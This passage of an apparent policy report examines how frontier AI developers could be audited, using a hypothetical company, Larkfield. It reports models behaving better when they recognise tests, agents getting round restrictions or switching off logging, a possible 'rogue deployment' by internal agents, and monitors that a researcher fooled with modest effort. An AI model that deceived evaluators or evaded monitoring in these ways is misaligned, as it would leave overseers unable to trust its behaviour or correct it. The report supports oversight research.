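5. Larkfield repeats the test at the auditor's request. The released model breaks into seven networks, which is still below the threshold.

Larkfield passes the audit, with the auditor signing an opinion that it substantially complied with its framework. The report describes the missed test as a deviation and recommends that Larkfield repeat the test whenever it retrains a model.

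#### What the adequacy assessor does

1. The IVO works out how the model could contribute to a catastrophe. One possibility is a criminal gang that uses it to attack many hospitals at once. The federal definition of catastrophic risk includes non-public help with a cyber weapon as well as attacks that a model carries out alone, so the gang counts even if people direct the attack.
2. The IVO builds twenty networks like those of small hospitals, with old software and few security staff. The model breaks into seventeen.
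3. It asks Larkfield to switch on the block in a test copy of the model, then tries to get round it by rewording requests and splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps.
4. It checks whether Larkfield would notice a customer preparing such an attack, and how quickly the company could cut off access.
5. It compares the model's benefits with the remaining risk, and concludes that the risk is greater without the block and the benefits are greater with it.

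The IVO signs an assessment that Larkfield's framework and safeguards do not achieve acceptable mitigation. It recommends that Larkfield switch on the block, add poorly defended networks to the test and lower the threshold.

Both signed opinions are correct. In Illinois, Larkfield would need only a compliance audit and could truthfully tell customers that an independent auditor had examined its safety practices.

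Larkfield could also pass the cost-benefit test without the block, a cheap safeguard, if the model's benefits were large enough to outweigh the risk. A drafter could prevent this by also requiring any safeguard that costs little compared with the risk it removes.

#### Changing the promise

A developer can also weaken a compliance audit by changing the framework. If Larkfield expected its next model to break into twelve networks, it could raise the threshold to fifteen before the test. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change, but the compliance auditor would check the company against the new threshold. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks and could use them to stop this, but the bill doesn't specify how strict the thresholds must be.

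Compliance audits also reward vague promises. Larkfield could easily break a promise to test on exactly twenty networks, but it could hardly break a promise to test "as appropriate". Publishing the framework helps a little because outsiders can criticise weak or vague promises.

### How much confidence an audit supports

Auditors can sign the same opinion on very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, make fewer assumptions, and move from conclusions mostly about a particular system to examining the whole organisation.

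| Level | What a reader can conclude | What the auditor must do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system performs, if the company's information is right | Review the system while relying heavily on the company's information | Peak of current practice; proposed starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its risks, with less need to take its word | Obtain more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
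| AAL-3 | How well the company manages its risks, with fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company did not deceive the auditor about anything material | Do all of this and rule out material deception | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure confidence, so they apply to both compliance audits and adequacy assessments. Suppose a Larkfield employee had changed the test log from eleven successful break-ins to six. An AAL-1 auditor who read the log would probably believe it. An AAL-2 auditor might discover the change by comparing the log with other company records. Only an AAL-4 auditor could assure readers that nobody had falsified anything important.

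METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show how much the evidence can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report and described itself as "relatively lightweight". A few weeks later, METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. That looks closer to AAL-2, although METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

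The FRONTIER Act doesn't set an assurance level. Compliance auditors must describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, and IVOs must describe any material limits on their access, so an expert reader could estimate the level. Requiring auditors to state the level would make this easier for everyone. But if the law required AAL-3 now, no auditor could provide it.

### What AEF-1 requires

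AEF-1 is a standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded the network and chairs it. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, explains how it meets AEF-1 under five headings:

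- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. The second version helps it find out what the model could do if someone got round the safeguards. If its access was too limited to assess something relevant, it says so publicly.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The developer may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts. SecureBio sometimes asks developers to cover its costs but never accepts funding that depends on the results.
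- **Analytic autonomy.** SecureBio chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own public report. The developer sees the report beforehand and can point out confidential business information.
- **Transparent methods and results.** SecureBio publishes which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, on which versions of the model and for how long.
- **Sensitive information.** SecureBio removes dangerous or legally protected details from its reports, but developers have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. It states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

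One question on the standard's checklist is whether any of the evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone with a job offer from the developer could truthfully answer no.

AEF-1 would be useful in a mandate as a minimum standard for the model tests that auditors rely on. If Larkfield's evaluator followed it, readers would know that the evaluator had reasonable access and controlled its own analysis, but not whether twenty well-defended corporate networks were the right thing to test or how many break-ins should count as too many. The FRONTIER Act tells compliance auditors to follow "generally accepted" auditing methods, but AEF-1 can't supply most of those because it covers evaluations, not audits of a company's conduct.

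### Whether anyone can audit adequacy yet

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees valuable roles for outside evaluators but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's aims match its developer's), but training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests.

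If this is right, an IVO that signed an opinion on Larkfield's safeguards would be making a guess look like a measurement. Customers and officials might then worry less than they should.

#### Rare failures and unrepresentative tests

Some of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose the IVO sends Larkfield's model 300 different requests for help with an attack, and the block stops all of them. If the requests are a random sample of what customers would send, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 3 divided by 300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. If customers sent 200,000 such requests a year, a 1% failure rate would let 2,000 through. Determined attackers also keep trying until something works, so the block's failure rate against them could be much higher.

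Tests can also fail to represent real use because the model recognises them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in models, reported that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% after they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take them. But they also found that models often reasoned that someone was testing them, and that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. The low rate may therefore be partly an effect of the test, and an auditor who saw only the 0.4% might give a much more confident opinion than the evidence justified.

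To detect leaked test questions, SecureBio keeps one set entirely private and compares a model's scores on that set with its scores on the questions SecureBio shares. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them in training. This comparison does not help with a model that recognises when it is being tested.

#### Results that depend on the analysis

Even an auditor with deep access may not reach a definite answer. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. If Larkfield had promised extra safeguards once its pace of progress doubled, whether it had crossed that threshold would depend on the choice of analysis.

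METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine this evidence. More access would have helped METR's readers, but it might not have produced agreement.

The problem may be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Time pressure makes it worse. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) noted that developers sometimes rush model testing before release.

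#### What auditors can still check

Much of what prevents a catastrophe lies outside the model. Even without knowing exactly how dangerous the model is, an auditor can check whether the company's monitoring works, whether staff can stop a release, and what happened the last time something went wrong. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to examine incidents of real-world harm and companies' training, oversight and safeguard practices, as well as the AI systems themselves.

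METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes this approach in more detail. METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents and assess whether training may have hidden evidence of worse behaviour. It would also assess whether AI agents working inside the company could cause serious harm without getting caught.

At Larkfield, an auditor could ask for every case in the past year in which an internal agent got round a restriction. Suppose there were eleven, and Larkfield's monitoring caught seven while engineers noticed the other four by chance. That would be strong evidence of weak monitoring, whatever the model's benchmark scores. The auditor could also compare the company's records with its official reports, because the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Such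 incidents include loss of control of a model and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring.

Evaluators can also ask the company for testable claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims. Larkfield might claim that its monitoring catches at least 95% of attempts by internal agents to switch off logging. If the auditor staged 100 varied attempts and the monitoring caught 81, the claim would be false. A mandate could require companies to make such claims, which partly answers Cotra's point that they don't make claims an outsider can check.

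METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot that combined model tests with company records. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This conclusion is a useful warning for officials, but it is far too tentative to count as a pass or a fail.

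#### What an honest opinion can say

The reply works well for compliance audits, which depend mostly on records and controls, but only partly for adequacy assessments. One successful attack on a test network can prove that a safeguard is inadequate, but a hundred failed attacks don't prove that it is adequate. An IVO can therefore tell Larkfield with some confidence that its threshold is too weak, but would struggle to certify that a better one was strong enough.

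This is a reason to change the wording of the opinion, not to drop adequacy assessments. The law could allow an IVO to conclude that:

- the safeguards are inadequate
- it found no material weakness within stated limits
- it cannot tell

After each assessment, the FRONTIER Act requires a signed opinion that states whether the developer's planned corrections are "adequate to ensure" acceptable mitigation. An honest IVO might sometimes have to say that it cannot tell, and the bill doesn't specify what should happen then.

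Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if those assumptions stopped being true. For Larkfield, the IVO might state that its opinion holds only while the block and the monitoring are active, and only until the company next retrains the model.

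## Who may carry out the audit and who is able to

Even a carefully worded audit opinion means little if Larkfield can hire anyone it likes to write it. The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that assess adequacy, California will require auditors to register, and Illinois requires only that they be competent. Any of these approaches would have to rely on the few people who know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have close ties to the companies they would examine.

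### The federal licence

To become an IVO under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an organisation must file a plan with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Besides the tests and methods it would use, the plan has to set out:

- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies change
- which subcontractors it would use
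- the technical qualifications of its own assessment staff and of any subcontractor

Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. A very cautious official could refuse every applicant on this ground, because an IVO can only recommend corrections and cannot make a developer's models safe.

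The Under Secretary must also find that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This test is much broader than the rule for compliance auditors, which only bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. An evaluator with no connection to Larkfield could fail it because of ties to OpenAI or Google. Read strictly, the test would exclude any organisation that depends on fees from AI developers, as every successful IVO would. The regulations would have to define independence in a way that permits assessment fees. California's registry law does this by providing that reasonable pay for an audit is not, by itself, a prohibited interest.

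The bill leaves most of the detail to those regulations. They must require IVOs to report where their funding and revenue come from and to audit their own staff and leaders for independence, but the bill doesn't limit income from any one source.

#### Losing the licence

The regulations must list findings that oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. Verifying models that turn out to be too risky is one of them, with the exception for an IVO that had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The others are that:

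- the plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- a change compromises its independence, as might happen if a developer invested in it
- new technology makes its methods obsolete
- it fails in its duties under section 5

An IVO could therefore do everything it promised and still lose its licence because models had changed. Dropping an outdated test that was in its plan would also be risky, so applicants should write plans that let them replace tests.

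Revoking an IVO's licence would hurt its client too. If Larkfield's IVO lost its licence in March, Larkfield would need another IVO immediately, because section 5 allows no time to find one. A drafter could add a grace period of perhaps 90 days. Milder sanctions would also help, since an official whose only sanction is revocation may ignore a modest fault. Section 5 sets fines for developers but not for IVOs, although the regulations could require corrective action short of revocation.

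#### Subcontractors

An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to an organisation with specialised expertise, but the IVO remains fully responsible for the result. For its share of the work, the subcontractor has the same duties as the IVO, including duties on staff qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The subcontractor does not appear to need its own licence.

Subcontracting for an IVO is probably the easiest way for a small evaluator to enter the market. A team of ten that tests models for biological risks could not follow Larkfield's governance, security and monitoring all year, but it could run the biological tests for an IVO that did. The IVO would still manage the relationship with the client and decide how much of the team's work to include in the report. If the team found something alarming, it would depend on the IVO to give the finding proper weight.

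#### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Suppose an IVO approves Larkfield's safeguards, and a criminal gang then uses the model to shut down hundreds of hospital networks. Sixty patients die and the hospitals lose $2 billion. The families could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The hospitals could not recover their $2 billion from the IVO, because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury.

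Wilful misconduct is very hard to prove. The bill takes its definition from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, under which the defendant must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, without justification and in disregard of an obvious risk. An IVO that followed its duties and the regulations could not legally be found to have committed it. The families could not demand documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

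Some protection from liability is reasonable, because a $2 billion claim would bankrupt any specialist evaluator, and without immunity only very large firms might apply. But the bill goes further than it needs to, since a merely careless IVO would risk its licence and reputation but no damages. Capping damages instead would give IVOs more reason to be careful. If the law limited damages to ten times the yearly fee, an IVO that charged Larkfield $3 million could owe up to $30 million, which it might be able to insure against.

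The immunity also does not cover some people who may need it. It applies to licensed IVOs, and section 4 gives compliance auditors no similar protection. Under the bill, a subcontractor stands "in the place of" the IVO, but the phrase appears in a clause about duties, so a court might not extend the immunity to subcontractors. A small laboratory could then face more legal risk than the large firm that hired it.

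### Registration in California and competence in Illinois

California's registry is much easier to enter. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether Larkfield had followed its safety framework, as SB 53 requires, would probably count.

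An applicant submits its contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. It also pays a yearly fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The law does not require the agency to test an applicant's competence, and the agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement.

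Most oversight of auditors happens after they register. Members of the public can report misconduct through the website, and an auditor may not silence or punish employees who report it. The agency can investigate an auditor and remove it from the registry, but before removing it, the agency must explain why and give the auditor a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision.

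Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants can meet the law's requirements on reports and independence by following their profession's own standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

SB 813 adds a higher rank of auditor, the IVO. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in July, two months before Newsom signed it. A seven-member commission would write standards for auditors and criteria for designating some of them as IVOs. The committee called IVOs "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. Two of the commission's seats would go to businesses that develop or deploy AI, one to the president of the Board of Accountancy, and one to an academic with experience in AI safety research. The July text reserved no seat for an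 AI evaluator.

Illinois does not require auditors to apply and keeps no list of them. Larkfield decides whether its auditor is competent, and the attorney general could challenge that decision only afterwards. The federal compliance audit would work similarly, although section 4(c) is slightly more specific. It requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired three such people for an earlier project might qualify. That standard seems acceptable for an audit that is mostly checking records and interviewing staff, but much too weak for an adequacy assessment.

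### Licensing or open entry

Licensing makes sense when buyers can't judge quality or don't want it. Larkfield is buying an examination of itself, so it may prefer a lenient examiner, and the public can't easily tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. Under a licensing system, an official checks examiners before Larkfield chooses one.

The industry has supplied another argument for licensing, probably unintentionally. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the registry bill because AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources. A licensing body could write the rules of conduct, but it would find the standards harder to write because officials also don't know how to measure whether a model would undermine human control. They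 can check an applicant's staff, finances, conflicts of interest and computer security fairly reliably, but would have far more trouble judging whether its tests would catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

#### Delay and established firms

Applying for a licence costs money before the licence brings in any income. If the application takes four people half a year, and each costs $250,000 a year, the total is $500,000. That is about 6% of the budget of an evaluator that spends $8 million a year, but very little for a large consulting firm. If the decision then takes another year, the small evaluator has to use donations or income from other work to keep its assessment team together, while the consulting firm can move its staff to other projects.

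Established firms can benefit from entry rules that newcomers find hard to meet, and some have supported them. BABL AI, which already sells audits of AI systems, reported that its founder and chief executive, Shea Brown, testified on California's registry bill and praised the bill's criteria for independence, transparency and professional conduct. The criteria may be good, but legislators should also hear from evaluators too small to send someone to a hearing.

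The FRONTIER Act would at least track the problem by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out and how independent they are from the AI industry.

#### Political control

A licence also gives the government power over who may criticise AI companies. Recent events at the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), show why this matters. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026). One director lost the job within days of getting it in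 April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISSI has had no permanent director since, and it has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the Associated Press story, some critics worry that the executive branch might politicise decisions about AI safety, and that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre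 more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

CAISSI would not necessarily issue the licences, but the Under Secretary would work in the same department, and the bill has the Secretary of Commerce make the appointment. The independence test is vague, which would give a hostile official wide discretion. Curi reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives already considered existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. An administration that disliked an evaluator's findings could cite such closeness to refuse it a licence, and a later administration could use the same test against consulting firms that sell AI products.

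The bill has some protections. The Under Secretary must make the licensing rules through the normal federal process, which includes public comment, and set up procedures for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. Stronger ones are available. A drafter could:

- give the decision to a commission whose members have fixed terms and several different appointers
- require written reasons for every refusal
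- set a deadline of, say, 120 days, after which a qualified applicant gets a provisional licence

The FRONTIER Act still looks right to require a licence for adequacy assessments but not for compliance audits. A reader can check a compliance report against the published framework, but has to take much more of an adequacy assessment on trust. Without a deadline for licensing decisions, though, the government can stop the assessments by doing nothing.

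### Personal conflicts of interest

Many of the ties that worry critics are between individuals, so rules about organisations miss them. Curi reported two such complaints about METR. The first was that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The second was that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR, which reviews Anthropic. Critics also object to links between METR staff and effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

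A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. METR's reply covers the timing of the board appointment but not the wider point about social ties.

In a report quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, METR itself acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants, because those rules would generally treat someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit as having a conflict of interest.

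The comparison with accountants is a better argument for keeping particular people off an audit than for excluding METR. US rules for financial audits bar people from working on a company's audit if their spouse sits on its board. On the same principle, METR would now have to keep Christiano's spouse off any review of OpenAI, but it could send someone else.

Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but they can't easily tell by how much, so a mandate would need firmer rules.

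#### What California's rules catch

California's law has the most detailed rules on individuals. Its general test bars auditors from the work if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. More specific rules cover some common cases. The last column shows situations that the specific rules don't cover, though the general test may.

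| Conflict | Specific rule in California | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Recent job at the developer | A 12-month wait for anyone who had a material part in the subject of the audit | Someone from another department could audit Larkfield a month after leaving it |
| Job offer | No seeking, negotiating or accepting a job while taking part in the audit | The auditor could apply to Larkfield the day after signing the report |
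| Consulting | No auditing of systems or controls that the auditor designed, built or ran | The auditor could sell Larkfield unrelated services |
| Shares | None | A team member could keep shares from an old job |
| Family | None | A team member's spouse could work at Larkfield |

The stricter 2025 version of the bill barred an auditor from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee said was "to prevent possible collusion". Under the weaker rule, someone who hopes to work at Larkfield can easily wait until the report is finished, so the rule does little to reduce the incentive to please a future employer.

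The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit has fewer rules. It bans financial interests and otherwise only requires the report to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. The ban applies to the "third party", which seems to mean the audit organisation, so a former Larkfield engineer with $2 million of Larkfield shares could apparently join the team as long as the report disclosed the shares. The licensing regulations for IVOs could be stricter.

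A complete ban on owning shares in AI developers would rule out anyone with a US index fund, since these funds hold Google and Meta. A workable rule would exempt diversified funds and require team members to sell other shares in AI developers before the audit starts. A team member with shares in a private developer may not be able to sell them, and would have to work on other audits until they could.

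#### Ties through investors and donors

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is too lenient about ties to family and friends, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an invented AI company founded by a brother and sister. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator funded by their father's charity. The father has also invested in the AI company. While the brother is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

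Some evaluators also have ties to AI developers through investors. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, was a lead investor in Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, and has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. METR takes no money from AI companies, but thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024. Neither tie is evidence of bias, but a rule that covers only direct financial interests between the auditor and the developer would miss both. An investor with a board seat at the evaluator could matter more than a junior employee's old shares in the developer.

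The rules could require evaluators to publish the names of their large owners and donors, along with those funders' major holdings in AI developers. Much stricter rules would exclude qualified people from a small specialist workforce, many of whom learned the work at the companies that now need auditing. Under California's 12-month rule, the Anthropic employee who joined METR might have to stay off audits of Anthropic for a year, but could audit OpenAI or Google immediately. A rule barring former staff of any frontier developer from auditing all such developers would keep that person off audits of all three companies.

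### Who could do the work

#### METR

METR probably has more experience of looking inside frontier developers than any other private evaluator. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, not counting leadership and policy staff. GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* gives its revenue for fiscal year 2024 as $13.6 million. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* dates the same revenue to 2025 and adds that METR spent $8.2 million and had $5.4 million in net assets, enough to cover about eight months of spending at that rate. METR has grown since, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

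Nearly all of METR's funding is philanthropic, from donors that include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, which would otherwise be expensive.

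METR has shown that it can do work close to an adequacy assessment. For the four-company risk report it published in 2026, one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and tried to defeat the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, as they would cover an AI model's written reasoning. Such testing is much more informative than a company's description of its monitoring.

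Staff numbers limit how often METR can do this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices in October. If METR put six people into each of the four companies in its risk report, it would need 24, or nearly all the technical staff listed on its website, leaving almost nobody to do the research behind its methods. Gyges also considers METR too thinly staffed to be a real check on Anthropic, and adds that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. Under a mandate, Anthropic would at least have to replace METR with another assessor.

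METR's current funding policy would prevent it from earning anything from a mandate under which developers pay their auditors. To do these audits, it would have to change the policy, work for free or get the money through an intermediary.

#### Other specialists

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as evaluators in larger, older industries do, and describes an accompanying conflict-of-interest policy. Apollo's strength is testing whether models deceive their developers or hide what they can do. Such testing is a necessary part of an adequacy assessment, but Apollo would need other skills, or partners, to judge a company's security and governance.

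SecureBio is similarly specialised in biological risks. It sometimes asks developers to cover its costs, but does not let the payment depend on the results. This policy would need little change if audits became mandatory.

Irregular already sells to developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both used its security tests. It announced $80 million of venture capital in September 2025, about ten times what METR spent in the year covered by its tax filing. That money would let it hire before audits become mandatory, which a nonprofit could hardly do. But its investors will expect growth and may push it towards security products for developers. If Irregular designed Larkfield's defences, California's rule against auditing one's own work would stop it from auditing those defences.

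Gray Swan, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models by attacking their safeguards. It also sells tools to protect models, so it could have the same conflict of interest. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A rule like the one for financial auditors would make it hard for Gray Swan to assess OpenAI's models but would still let it assess Google's or Meta's.

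BABL AI's experience is in auditing AI systems against written rules, so it would be better suited to a compliance audit than to testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

#### Accounting and consulting firms

Large firms have the staff and money that specialists lack. Accenture reported revenue of $69.7 billion for the year to August 2025, or roughly as much every hour as METR spent in that whole year. Deloitte, the largest accounting firm, reported $70.5 billion for the year to May 2025. These firms know how to sample records, document evidence and sign opinions that may end up in court. Since the Illinois audit is mainly about compliance, they could probably start selling it once they hired a few experts on frontier models.

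Consulting firms have already begun to enter the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators alongside METR, and mentioned early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Eric Syphard, the head of AI at Booz Allen, complained to Curi that existing evaluations focus on performance and that many don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request.

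Consulting firms' main weakness as auditors is the other business they do with developers. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's models. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend much on Anthropic, but the partners who run the joint business might have a lot to lose from a damning report. The FRONTIER Act's test of independence from the whole AI industry could also exclude the firm altogether.

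#### What each could do under a mandate

| Organisation | Money from developers | Most suitable work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it, but uses free model access | Adequacy assessment, especially loss of control | Few staff; its policy on funding |
| Apollo Research | Favours fair payment | Tests for deception within an assessment | Narrow specialism |
| SecureBio | Sometimes accepts costs | Biological tests within an assessment | Narrow specialism |
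| Irregular | Sells to developers | Cybersecurity tests within an assessment | Investors' stakes; other security work for developers |
| Gray Swan | Sells to developers | Attacks on safeguards | A founder's link to OpenAI; its own security products |
| BABL AI | Sells audits to companies | Compliance audit | Little record with frontier models |
| Accounting and consulting firms | Large commercial relationships | Compliance audit; managing a full assessment | Other business with developers; few frontier specialists |

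No organisation in the table could easily assess a very large developer alone, so a team would probably do the work. A consulting firm might hold the licence, examine Larkfield's governance and records, and subcontract the cybersecurity tests to Irregular, the biological tests to SecureBio and the deception tests to Apollo. Each subcontractor would have to meet the conflict-of-interest rules, so a problem with one could delay the whole assessment.

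Counting licences would then overstate the supply of auditors. If three consulting firms each named Irregular, SecureBio and Apollo in their plans, the Under Secretary could grant three licences. Larkfield would have three IVOs to choose from, but all three would rely on the same few specialists. If those specialists were busy at OpenAI, none of the firms could audit Larkfield properly.

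## What the auditor may see and what may be published

A skilled auditor can miss a serious problem if the developer decides what the auditor sees. If the developer also controls the report, the public may never hear about a problem the auditor does find. Developers have mostly had both powers so far. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal right to information and limit what developers could cut from published reports.

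### Levels of access

Any customer can send a model requests and read its replies. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees nothing of what happens in between. White-box access adds the model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning a request into a reply, and may include its weights. Grey-box access is between the two and might include the probability the model gave to each word it could have written next.

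An auditor also needs evidence from outside the model, such as test records and interviews. The table shows what each kind of access could reveal at Larkfield.

| What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to requests | Whether rewording a request gets round the block on attacks | Whether the model behaves better because it recognises a test |
| Word probabilities | Whether the model nearly agreed to a request it refused | Why it nearly agreed |
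| The model's written reasoning | Whether it mentions a test or plans to hide something | Anything it doesn't write down |
| Activations and weights | Signs of lying that don't appear in the reply | Weaknesses in the company around the model |
| Records | Skipped tests, altered results and past incidents | Anything nobody recorded |
| Staff | Whether the head of safety could really delay a release | What staff don't know or won't admit |
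| Company systems | Whether monitoring catches a staged attempt to switch off logging | Very little, if the auditor has enough time and skill |

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send requests to the model did not.

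### Whether more data can replace access

Developers resist giving auditors deep access, so Goyal and colleagues asked whether more queries or more computing power could make up for shallower access. They simulated three kinds of audit, each with a small neural network called a probe as the auditor. Each probe learned from labelled examples to answer a single question.

| Audit question | Models audited | Queries | Probe size in parameters |
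|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
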